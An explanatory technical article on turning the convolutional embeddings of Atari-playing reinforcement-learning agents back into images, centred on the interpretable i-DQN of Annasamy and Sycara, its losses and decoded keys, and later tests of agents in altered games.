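# Reconstructing images from the convolutional features of game-playing agents: what they show and where they mislead

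## What is a convolutional embedding, and what does reconstructing one involve?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward. When the task is a video game, the agent's input is the screen, and a neural network uses it to choose a joystick action. The early layers of that network are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. A linear layer then condenses these responses into a short vector of numbers, the *embedding*. The part of the network that computes the embedding is the *encoder*.

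Everything the agent takes from the screen passes through the embedding, so it is the natural place to look for what the agent has learned. But 256 unlabelled numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Reconstruction turns the numbers back into an image, which a person can compare with the game. The meaning of that image depends a good deal on how the encoder was made and which reconstruction procedure was used.

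### Learning from the score

The usual test bed is a set of games for the Atari 2600 console. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, which learned seven of these games from only the pixels, the score, the possible actions and a signal that the game was over. For a situation s and each available action a, a Q-network outputs a Q-value, Q(s, a). This is an estimate of the total reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The agent plays by taking the action with the highest Q-value, which is called greedy choice. During training it also makes some random moves to explore other actions.

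The training signal comes from a consistency requirement. If the agent takes action a, collects reward r and lands in situation s′, then Q(s, a) ought to equal the *Bellman target*:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Training changes the network's weights so as to shrink the squared difference (y − Q(s, a))². Take γ = 0.99, no immediate reward, and a best next Q-value of 5. The target is then 4.95, and training nudges an estimate of 4 upwards. The target is itself built from the network's own estimates, a trick that Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues (2017), in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe under its usual name, bootstrapping.

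### From 28,224 numbers to 256

A raw Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels and has a palette of 128 colours. Preprocessing converts it to greyscale and reduces it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the last four such frames together, because a single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. The input is therefore 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers.

The table follows this input through the encoder of the interpretable deep Q-network (i-DQN). In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) trained this network both to play and to reconstruct its input. "Stride" is the number of positions a filter moves at each step.

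| Stage | Operation | Output | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 4 frames of 84×84 | 28,224 |
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8×8, stride 4 | 32 maps of 20×20 | 12,800 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4×4, stride 2 | 64 maps of 9×9 | 5,184 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 64 maps of 7×7 | 3,136 |
| Linear layer | weighted sums of all 3,136 | one vector | 256 |

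A filter in the first layer has an 8 by 8 grid of weights for each of the four frames. The layer multiplies these weights by the pixels underneath, adds up the products, replaces a negative sum with zero, then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats. The filter fits in (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions in each direction, so it produces a 20 by 20 map. Later layers apply their filters to the previous layer's maps in the same way. By the third convolution, each number depends on a patch of screen 36 pixels wide, and the patches for neighbouring numbers start 8 pixels apart.

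The feature maps before the linear layer preserve the layout of the screen, so the top left of a map corresponds to the top left of the picture. Each of the linear layer's 256 outputs combines values from the whole screen, so no output corresponds to a particular location. If the embedding encodes a ball's position, it does so in the pattern of its values, and any procedure that draws the ball has to infer the position from that pattern.

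Layer sizes vary a little between agents. The 2013 network had two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 256 units. Its 2015 successor has the three convolutional layers in the table, followed by a layer of 512 units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes this network layer by layer. Researchers still use its convolutional layers, including in the agents in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), which also turn four grey frames into 3,136 numbers.

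### Nothing in the loss preserves the picture

The Bellman loss compares one estimate of future reward with another, and does not depend on whether the screen can be reconstructed from the embedding. If two screens have the same correct Q-values, the encoder can map them to the same vector or to different ones without increasing the loss. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which details of the screen an ordinary Q-network keeps.

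Some earlier systems first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it, and later learned to play from the compressed code. That first stage was meant only to preserve the picture. Mnih and colleagues dropped it and trained the entire network on the game, hoping for features "directly relevant to discriminating action-values".

An embedding would not have to discard the picture for lack of room. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) notes that the console's memory, which contains the true state of the game, is only 1,024 bits. An embedding of 256 numbers at 32 bits each has eight times that capacity, so in principle it could hold the full state.

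An embedding from ordinary training may well carry detail that the game doesn't require. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimates that about five variables describe Pong completely: the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. Norton left the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained only the layers after them, using a learning algorithm other than Q-learning. In a version of Pong without randomness, the agents came to rely on one to three of the 64 units in the first trained layer, and switching those units off lowered the score to −21, the worst possible. When Norton trained the convolutional layers as well, 58 to 64 of the units were active. So an agent can play Pong using very few units, but ordinary training does not seem to produce agents that do.

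### Two ways back to an image

Both methods of reconstruction took their present form on image classifiers, above all on AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

One method is a search. Write Φ for the encoder and Φ₀ for the embedding to be inverted. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from an image of random noise, compute its features, and alter the pixels step by step so that the features move towards Φ₀. The search looks for the image x that minimises

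‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the mismatch between the two sets of features, and the original image enters the formula only through its features. R(x) penalises images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

There is usually no single reconstruction, because an encoder that discards information maps many images to the same vector. The search finds one of them. Mahendran and Vedaldi produced several reconstructions from one vector and studied how they differed. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the deepest layers of AlexNet showed multiple birds, or parts of birds, in various positions and sizes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty R, the features still matched very accurately, but the images hardly resembled photographs. Much of a reconstruction's resemblance to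 a photograph therefore comes from the penalty rather than the network under study.

The other method trains a *decoder*, a second network that maps embeddings to images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, ran a large collection of photographs through an encoder whose weights they held fixed, and kept each photograph x together with its features Φ(x). They then trained the decoder f to minimise the average of

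‖x − f(Φ(x))‖²

over the collection. This penalty counts errors in pixels, where the search counts errors in features. The decoder that minimises it has a known form: for each embedding it returns the average of all the images that share that embedding, weighted by how common they are. Where those images agree the reconstruction is sharp, and where they disagree it is blurred.

Suppose an encoder for Pong had lost all information about the ball's height. A search would draw the ball at an arbitrary height, since every height matches the features equally well. A decoder would produce a faint vertical smear. Each image would satisfy its method's objective, but someone who saw only the sharp ball might easily conclude that the features encoded its height.

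The two methods have given conflicting impressions of the same network. From the higher layers of AlexNet, the search produced fairly sharp images that lost the colours and positions of objects. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder produced blurry images with the colours right and the objects roughly in place, so the features did contain that information. Presumably colour and position affected the features so little that the search could get them wrong and still match the features closely. The blur was also a drawback, and in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted AlexNet again with a training objective that did not reward averaging in the same way.

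A trained decoder is also faster. On the hardware of the time, it took about five milliseconds per image, while the search took about six seconds, which matters to anyone with thousands of game frames to inspect.

Whether the encoder stays fixed also matters. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the encoder along with the decoder, reconstructions from the higher layers became far more accurate. They took the difference in accuracy as an estimate of the information lost by training the encoder for classification. The i-DQN's encoder is also trained jointly with its decoder, because the network's loss includes a reconstruction term. Its embeddings are therefore trained partly to make reconstruction possible, unlike those of an ordinary Q-network.

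Both methods remain in use. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained decoders on the fixed features of newer image encoders, again with a squared pixel error. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, used search and found that many embeddings can correspond to almost the same image. Mahendran and Vedaldi had studied the reverse case, in which many images share one embedding. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani added noise to an image's features before inverting them. In the lower layers of VGG19, another image classifier, they could still recover almost the same image after moving the features a correlation distance of 0.7, where 0 means perfectly correlated and 1 means uncorrelated.

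A game-playing agent's Q-values depend on the embedding, so a shift in the embedding that leaves the reconstruction unchanged could still alter them. Onoo and colleagues did not study agents, but they found that layers with more units tended to leave more room for such shifts, so a vector of 256 numbers probably leaves less.

### What gets turned into an image

The simplest case is the embedding of a real frame, where anyone can compare the reconstruction with the original and count the errors.

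A decoder can also make a picture from a vector that no frame produced. The i-DQN contains such vectors, called *keys*. Each key represents one action paired with one expected return, and training adjusts its numbers directly. A key has the same length as an embedding, so the decoder can process it, but there is no original frame to compare the picture with. Annasamy and Sycara note that their decoder was not trained on the keys.

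It is unclear how far to trust a decoder on unfamiliar vectors. Dosovitskiy and Brox fed theirs random vectors, drawing each number independently from the values it normally takes. The images decoded from random vectors for AlexNet's fully connected layers looked somewhat like real photographs, although the vectors had not come from any photograph. A plausible image is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents anything. Allakhverdov and colleagues also warn that a decoder may produce inconsistent or implausible images in regions of feature space that its training data hardly covered.

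*Activation maximisation* searches for an image that makes one number in the network as large as possible, rather than one that matches a target vector. The number may be the activity of a single unit or one of the network's outputs, such as the Q-value of firing. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, treat this as a variant of their search. They keep the penalty on unnatural images but minimise −Φᵢ(x), the negative of the chosen number, instead of the feature mismatch. The resulting image produces a strong response in the unit or output, but it need not be a screen that the game could display.

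### Three questions an image may be taken to answer

Reconstruction directly tests what can be recovered from the features, within the limits of the particular decoder or search. Mahendran and Vedaldi claimed no more than this. They described their method as a way to investigate what information a network's output preserves, whereas certain other visualisations are used to investigate how the network produces that output.

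If a decoder perfectly restores the score digits at the top of the Pong screen, the digits are recoverable from the embedding. Whether they affect how the agent plays depends on the layers after the embedding. The direct way to find out is to change the digits and watch what the agent does.

The question *Why did the agent choose this action?* is about a single frame and compares actions, such as moving up instead of down. An agent may rely on the ball's position throughout a game, but on one particular frame the position of its own paddle may make one Q-value higher than the other. A faithful reconstruction of that frame would show both the ball and the paddle, but not which of them determined the action.

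## How was a Q-network built whose embeddings can be turned into images?

An ordinary Q-network ends in a linear layer that outputs one Q-value per action. In the i-DQN, Annasamy and Sycara replaced that layer with a table of keys and connected a decoder to the embedding h(s), a vector of 256 numbers. The network therefore computes both the Q-values and a reconstruction of the screen from h(s).

### Keys, values and attention

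Each action has 20 keys, and each key is paired with a number, its value, which represents a return (the discounted sum of future rewards). According to the paper, the 20 values are drawn at random once, between −25 and 25, and every action uses the same ones. Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, has nine actions and so needs 180 keys. The keys start as small random vectors, and training adjusts them along with the network's other weights but doesn't change the values.

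To rate an action, the network takes the dot product of h(s) with each of that action's keys, k₁ to k₂₀. That is, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. A softmax then converts the 20 dot products into positive weights that sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(h(s)·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h(s)·kⱼ)

These are the attention weights. The Q-value is the average of the values, weighted by attention:

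Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Suppose an action has only three keys, their values are −10, 0 and 25, and their dot products with the embedding are 0, 1 and 3.

| Value | Dot product | exp(dot product) | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | −0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 21.09 |
| Total | | 23.80 | 1.000 | 20.67 |

The Q-value is about 20.7. The last key dominates because the softmax is exponential, so a lead of 2 in the dot product multiplies the weight by e², or about 7.4.

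Annasamy and Sycara think of each key, loosely, as the centre of a cluster. The key for "right, 25" would sit in the middle of the embeddings of all screens on which the agent expects a return of 25 from moving right. The dot product does not guarantee this, because it depends on a key's length as well as its closeness to the embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and an action had two keys, (1, 0) and (3, 0). The embedding (1, 0) would be identical to the first key, but its dot product would be 1 with the first key and 3 with the second, so the second would get 88% of the weight. The problem is slight if the trained keys have similar lengths.

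Annasamy and Sycara checked whether keys and embeddings occupy the same region by plotting both with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. In Space Invaders, Qbert and Ms. Pac-Man, the keys for a return of 25 lay among the embeddings of real screens. The embeddings also formed clear clusters, unlike those of an ordinary Q-network. These results are encouraging, but distances in a t-SNE plot are only a rough guide to distances in the original 256 dimensions.

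### Four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = 1.0 × Bellman + 1.0 × distributional + 0.05 × reconstruction + 0.01 × diversity

The **Bellman loss** is (Q(s, a) − y)², as in an ordinary Q-network. On its own, it would give the keys little meaning, because it constrains only the weighted average of their values. For example, a Q-value of 7.5 can come from half the weight on −10 and half on 25, or from 70% on 0 and 30% on 25. A key could therefore attract many screens whose return is far from its value.

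The **distributional loss** trains the i-DQN to use its attention weights as probabilities of returns, so a weight of 0.844 on the value 25 means the network predicts an 84% chance of a return of 25. The loss comes from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, in which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trained a network to predict the probability of each of a fixed set of returns instead of only the average.

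To build the target, the algorithm takes the attention weights for the best action in the next situation and moves each value v to r + γv, as the Bellman target does with a Q-value. A moved value usually lands between two fixed values, so a projection step divides its probability between them, with more going to the nearer one. If the neighbours are 0 and 25, a moved value of 10 passes 60% of its probability to 0 and 40% to 25. The average is still 10, and *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the projection preserves the average as long as the moved values stay within the fixed range.

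Write mᵢ for the resulting target probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between target and prediction:

−Σᵢ mᵢ log wᵢ

The loss is smallest when the weights equal the targets. Annasamy and Sycara print the formula without the logarithm. Without it, the loss would be smallest when all the weight is on the most likely value, so the omission is presumably a misprint. The loss is still in use, and *XQCfD* (2026) gives it with the logarithm.

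In Ms. Pac-Man, the distributional loss seems to matter more for the score than the Bellman loss. Raising only the distributional weight to 10 gave a score of 4,916, while raising only the Bellman weight to 10 gave 4,054, each averaged over three trials. Both scores were lower than with the standard weights.

The **reconstruction loss** makes the embedding decodable:

½‖ŝ − s‖²

Here s is the original input and ŝ is the decoder's output. This loss trains both the encoder and the decoder, and raising its weight gave clearer images but lower scores. The decoder roughly reverses the encoder. It has a linear layer followed by deconvolution layers, which enlarge the feature maps through sizes of 7×7, 9×9 and 20×20.

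The paper's formula adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all the pixels, but its text describes a mean. For an input of 28,224 numbers, the two differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, so the weight of 0.05 does not mean that reconstruction had a twentieth of the Bellman loss's influence.

The **diversity loss** guards against a failure early in training, when the network can settle on a few keys and ignore the rest. Put the attention weights for a batch of screens into a matrix A, with one row per screen and one column per key. The loss is

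‖AAᵀ − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each off-diagonal entry of AAᵀ measures how much two screens share the same keys, and the loss pushes it towards 0. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one screen's squared weights, and the loss pushes it towards 1. Since the weights themselves sum to 1, that is possible only if one key has all the weight. In Pong, the network without this loss could end up using a small set of keys for each action. With it, the attention spread over more keys across the batch, and for any one screen it concentrated on very few.

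The loss can never reach zero, because a batch contains 32 screens and each action has only 20 keys, so some screens have to share a key. The loss also penalises two screens with the same expected return for using the same key, even though a key is meant to be the centre of all such screens. The loss has a small weight of 0.01, which presumably keeps this conflict minor.

### From a key to an image

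After training, the decoder can turn the key for any chosen action and value into an image. For Ms. Pac-Man this can yield 180 images, one for each combination of action and value. The images for a return of 25 show yellow blobs scattered around the maze.

Annasamy and Sycara call these images "global explanations" because they are supposed to describe what the network has learned regardless of the input. The image for "right, 25" would show what generally leads the network to assign a value of 25 to moving right. A local explanation covers the network's output for a single input. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of one frame to which the output is most sensitive.

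That reading holds only if the key is typical of the screens that attend to it, which nothing in the training directly enforces. The decoder does not train on the keys, and they affect the network only through their dot products with the embeddings. A key can have a large dot product with many different embeddings, some of which may decode to images quite unlike the key's.

Annasamy and Sycara seem to overstate the difficulty when they say that it is "almost impossible" to find comparable vectors in the network of Bellemare and colleagues because that network has fully connected layers in place of keys. A table of keys is algebraically a linear layer without constant terms, and each key is one row of its weights. The final layer of the earlier network also has a row of weights for each action and return, so a researcher could train a decoder on the layer before it and then decode those rows.

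Ordinary Q-networks replace negative numbers in their last hidden layer with zero, so a row of weights containing negative numbers is unlike anything the decoder has been trained on. The i-DQN has a practical advantage because it skips that step, so its embeddings and keys can contain both positive and negative numbers.

### The exploration bonus

In place of an ordinary Q-network's random moves, the i-DQN adds a bonus to each Q-value during training and takes the action with the highest total:

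Q(s, a) + 0.01 × U(s, a)

U is meant to be the standard deviation of the values under the attention weights, so the bonus favours actions whose predicted returns are spread out. The correct formula is

U(s, a) = √(Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ² − Q(s, a)²)

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the printed version takes the square root of zero or a negative number. In the three-key example, the average of the squares is 531.6 and the square of the average is 427.4. The correct formula gives √104.1, or about 10.2, while the printed one gives the square root of −104.1, which is not a real number.

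The bonus in the example is about 0.1 after scaling by 0.01. Values between −25 and 25 have a standard deviation of at most 25, so the bonus can't exceed 0.25. It can therefore change which action is chosen only when the Q-values are already very close.

Annasamy and Sycara describe the spread as the model's uncertainty, but Bellemare and colleagues stated that their distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with the game, not uncertainty about the game itself. An action with a well-known but variable reward would therefore keep receiving a bonus however often the agent had tried it. Early in training, the spread may also reflect keys that have not yet settled, so the two interpretations are hard to separate. The diversity loss makes U harder still to interpret, because it concentrates attention on one key and so drives U towards zero.

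### Training scores

Annasamy and Sycara compared the i-DQN with Double DQN, a version of the original deep Q-network that overestimates returns less, because researchers would learn little about agents that play well from an interpretable agent that plays badly. They trained both for 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play. The last column gives published final scores for the distributional network of Bellemare and colleagues, which trained for up to 200 million frames.

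| Game | Double DQN, 10M frames | i-DQN, 10M frames | Distributional network, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,533 | 2,381 | 4,056 |
| Freeway | 22.5 | 28.8 | 33.6 |
| Frostbite | 754 | 3,968 | 3,938 |
| Gravitar | 280 | 517 | 681 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,251 | 6,132 | 3,769 |
| Qbert | 10,227 | 19,138 | 16,956 |
| Space Invaders | 563 | 979 | 6,869 |
| Venture | 71 | 985 | 1,107 |

The i-DQN beat Double DQN in all eight games and beat the distributional network's final score in three of them. It took roughly twice as long to train as Double DQN.

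The comparison does not show which part of the design was responsible. The Double DQN agents explored with random moves instead of the bonus that the i-DQN agents used, and they also lacked the distributional loss. Random moves can also lower a score directly, for example by sending Ms. Pac-Man into a ghost. The bonus may have contributed little, since Annasamy and Sycara tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and found no significant effect on the scores.

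The absolute scores are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from training and each is an average of the best results from three runs. For Ms. Pac-Man, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) lists a human score of 15,693. The paper's own agent scored 25,304, although it received the positions of the game's objects instead of raw pixels. The i-DQN was thus a competent Q-network for its time but scored far below a human player in this game.

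### A ceiling on the return

Each Q-value in the i-DQN is a weighted average of 20 fixed values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The code probably spaced these values evenly, as Bellemare and colleagues did. With a range of −25 to 25, that makes the upper limit 25. The supplement labels four of the Ms. Pac-Man keys 25, 3, −11 and −25, which are exactly the labels that even spacing would give if the decimals were dropped. If the values were instead drawn at random from that range, the highest would be about 22.6 on average.

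Whether 25 is a lot depends on the game's rewards. Mnih and colleagues had counted every positive reward as 1, a practice known as reward clipping. The i-DQN did not clip rewards, according to its table of settings. A pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points, according to van Seijen and colleagues. A power pellet, which makes the ghosts edible for a while, is worth 50, a ghost 200 to 1,600, and a fruit 100 to 5,000.

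Unless the code rescaled these rewards in a way the table omits, three pellets in quick succession exceed the ceiling, as does a single power pellet. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an agent that ate one pellet every 50 steps (about three seconds) would have a return of roughly 25 each time it ate one.

The two main losses then push the predicted value toward different targets. Suppose the agent eats a pellet, and the best action in the next situation has the weights from the three-key example. The Bellman target is 10 + 0.99 × 20.67 = 30.5, which no set of weights can reach. In the distributional target, the value 25 moves to 34.75, which is outside the range. The projection assigns all probability above the top value to the top value itself (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018, *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*), so the projected distribution has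 an average of only 22.2.

*A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this family of methods uses a fixed range, which researchers often have to readjust for tasks with different reward sizes. The i-DQN's range is ample for Pong, where each rally is worth one point, but looks far too narrow for Ms. Pac-Man.

The bottom half of the range has the opposite problem, because about half the keys have negative values and no Ms. Pac-Man screen has a negative return. The game's score never goes down, so van Seijen and colleagues had to add their own penalty for touching a ghost. The supplement includes images decoded from the keys for two of these impossible returns, −11 and −25.

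The agent could still play reasonably well under the ceiling. If the network learned the capped targets exactly, eating a pellet would normally have a Q-value of 25, and a screen k steps earlier would have 25 × 0.99ᵏ, which is 23.8 at five steps and 20.4 at twenty. The agent could still use the Q-values to head for the nearest points, but not to tell a pellet from an equally close ghost worth 1,600.

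The keys for a return of 25 may therefore match every screen whose return is at or above the ceiling. In Ms. Pac-Man, that could be most of the screens on which the agent is about to score any points. An image labelled "right, 25" would then represent very different situations, with returns from 25 into the thousands.

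## What did the reconstructed images suggest, and did altered games bear it out?

### Blobs in the maze

In Ms. Pac-Man, the images that Annasamy and Sycara decoded from the keys for a return of 25 show yellow blobs in many places, whatever the action. Alongside the usual greyscale agent, they ran a version that received full-colour frames, which is presumably where the colour comes from. The images are clearest for right, down-left and up-left, the actions the agent took most often, which made up nearly 65% of its moves. The Space Invaders images show particular arrangements of the player's gun and the alien ships.

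Annasamy and Sycara took the blobs to be Ms. Pac-Man. They hypothesised that the network memorises her positions, so that whenever she is at one of the places marked in the image for "right, 25", the agent moves right and expects a return of 25. They illustrate this with five screens, which they picked because the agent's choice matched the image. Across whole games, the images predicted the agent's action at most about 31% of the time, well short of the 80–90% that Annasamy and Sycara said would point to memorisation.

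The blobs might look much the same if the agent had learned something more general, such as moving towards the nearest pellet. The walls of the maze do not move, so going right leads to reward only in certain corridors, and the key for "right, 25" would have to match screens with Ms. Pac-Man in any of them. The decoder turns that key into a single picture, which can't show a rule that holds in many places. The picture would probably blend the examples, with a yellow blob for each.

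An experiment in the supplement supports the hypothesis more directly. Annasamy and Sycara took four training screens on which the agent had moved down-left, up-left, up-right and up, and combined them by keeping the highest value at each pixel. The combined screen contains four Ms. Pac-Men, which can never happen in the game. All four actions received strong attention on this screen, and the saliency map for each action highlighted almost the same region as before. Each action therefore seems to depend mainly on one part of the board, even with three more Ms. Pac-Men elsewhere. But the combined screen also keeps most of the pellets and ghosts around each Ms. Pac-Man, so a network that responded to her position relative to a nearby pellet could have given the same result.

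### An extra pellet and an inverted triangle

An agent that relies on familiar positions should overlook a change beside a familiar route. Annasamy and Sycara tested this by having a person play until the desired situation arose, because OpenAI Gym, the software library that ran the games, gave no access to a game's internal state.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent faced a situation like one from training, but with an extra pellet next to its usual path. It repeated its moves from training and left the pellet uneaten. Its attention was sharply concentrated at the start, and Annasamy and Sycara inferred that the embedding had probably not captured the pellet at all.

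In Space Invaders, the agent tended strongly to shoot from the far left of the screen. During training, this helped it clear a triangular group of aliens and reach the next level. When the triangle was upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens.

Annasamy and Sycara concluded that the convolutional features are "extremely shallow" and that the agent does not model interactions between objects. Even after 10 million frames, they wrote, it had not learned how Ms. Pac-Man relates in general to pellets or ghosts. They suggested that if a network can reach the right Q-values from features of the particular situations in its training data, nothing in the training pushes it to learn more general relations.

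The images were somewhat useful, because they led to predictions that could have turned out wrong. But Annasamy and Sycara designed the tests after looking at both the images and recordings of the trained agent, and anyone watching it play Space Invaders would probably notice that it shoots from the left. They also ran only a few tests, and they presented example sequences instead of counting how often the agent failed.

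The supplement adds more Ms. Pac-Man cases in which the agent misses a pellet or repeats its training moves. Annasamy and Sycara built one of these cases for Double DQN, so the problem is probably not specific to the i-DQN's keys and extra losses. They did not run the tests on an agent with more varied training, which would have shown whether a Q-network of this kind could pass them.

### Was the pellet missing from the embedding?

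An agent can leave a pellet uneaten even if its embedding represents the pellet well, because the layers after the embedding may have learned to value one route. The i-DQN may also have passed the pellet by because its Q-values cannot exceed about 25. If several more pellets lie close together on the usual path, staying on it and eating the extra pellet first can both have Q-values at that ceiling, so neither action ranks higher. Double DQN has no such ceiling, so this can't explain its failure, but that failure is a single example.

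The sharp attention is weak evidence too. The diversity loss concentrates attention on very few keys anyway, so the i-DQN will often appear confident even when its encoding leaves out something on the screen. Comparing the embeddings of the same screen with and without the extra pellet would have been a more direct test. If they were identical, the encoder must have discarded the pellet; otherwise, the problem would be in how the network used the difference.

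The Space Invaders test has a similar ambiguity. An agent that always shoots from the left will rarely, if ever, meet an inverted triangle in training. Its Q-values for that situation therefore get little or no correction, and they may be wrong even if the embedding records the position of every alien. Annasamy and Sycara note that an agent's biases largely determine which examples it learns from.

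Both tests show that the agent's habits carried over to situations where they no longer worked, but they give much less support to the claim about features.

### A game that repeats itself

In a deterministic game, the same actions from the same start always lead to the same screens, so an agent can score well by learning one good sequence of moves, without reacting to anything. Researchers often prevent this with *sticky actions*, where the game randomly repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, usually with a probability of 25%. A sequence with ten changes of direction would then go exactly to plan only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

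The i-DQN probably trained without this safeguard. The supplement labels one of its experiments "PongNoFrameskip-v4", and Gym used "v4" for versions without sticky actions. The paper's list of settings also doesn't mention sticky actions. The other games presumably used the same kind of version.

Some randomness may have remained at the start of each game. Code commonly used to prepare these versions, such as that in Digideep's *atari wrappers*, starts each game with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent does nothing. If the i-DQN's code did the same, each game had one of about 30 openings.

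After the opening, the i-DQN had unusually little variety to learn from. An ordinary Q-network makes random moves that push it off its usual route, but the i-DQN explored only through its exploration bonus. With fixed weights in a deterministic game, it would follow the same route every time from a given opening. Its routes changed during training only because learning changed its weights.

The i-DQN also had a small replay buffer, the store of recent experience from which a Q-network learns. It held 10,000 steps, or about 11 minutes of play, while Digideep gives one million frames as the usual size for a deep Q-network. With a buffer this small, most of the training examples at any moment would come from the agent's current route.

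These conditions make it easier to learn a fixed sequence of moves, which the pellet and triangle tests seem to have detected. The images suggested a slightly different strategy of choosing actions based on position. That strategy still works with sticky actions, because Ms. Pac-Man can go right from a given position even if she arrives there a moment late. But in a deterministic game, it would also produce the same sequence every time, so the tests cannot distinguish between the two.

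### Later agents in altered games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger set of tests of this kind, HackAtari, which contains more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. The software alters a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. Most alterations are meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder, so that a lower score can't be attributed to a harder task.

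Delfosse and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on 17 games and about 30 alterations, with 30 episodes for each version. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames with sticky actions. That is 20 times as long as the i-DQN, and none of them could have relied on a fixed list of moves. (One of these agents is also called i-DQN, but it is an unrelated design, the iterated Q-network.)

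The table gives some of the scores for three agents. DQN is the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues. PPO and IMPALA learn action probabilities directly instead of choosing actions by Q-value. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game | Alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
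| Space Invaders | shields moved by 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Space Invaders | shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Pong | opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout | all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

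The Ms. Pac-Man result fits the memorisation hypothesis. A memorised move such as "go right from here" may lead into a wall in a new maze, and PPO kept only about 5% of its score. The Space Invaders result is more striking, because people often don't notice that the shields have moved. Shifting them by one pixel cut DQN's score by roughly two thirds, and shifting them by three pixels cut it by almost nine tenths. PPO's score hardly changed with the one-pixel shift, so an agent that learns from pixels need not be this sensitive.

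In Pong, the failure has a different cause. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues report earlier evidence that agents learn to use the paddle this way. When the opponent stops moving, its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height. These agents lost badly even though they had learned a regularity that held throughout training, rather than a set of positions.

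Kangaroo is probably a different case. The player is supposed to climb to a young kangaroo but can also score by punching monkeys. According to Delfosse and colleagues, agents prioritise fighting enemies over the rescue. Without any monkeys, an agent with that priority has little to do. A low score in an altered game therefore shows that the agent depended on whatever changed, but not that it had memorised anything.

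To check that the alterations were fair, Delfosse and colleagues also recruited about 130 people and assigned each to one of 15 games. After practising for 10 to 15 minutes, each person played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Human scores rose clearly in 13 of the games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of them. Human scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, or that they too had learned a safe path that did not work in the new maze. The new maze is therefore not a clear example of an easier game, although every agent's score fell far more than the human scores did.

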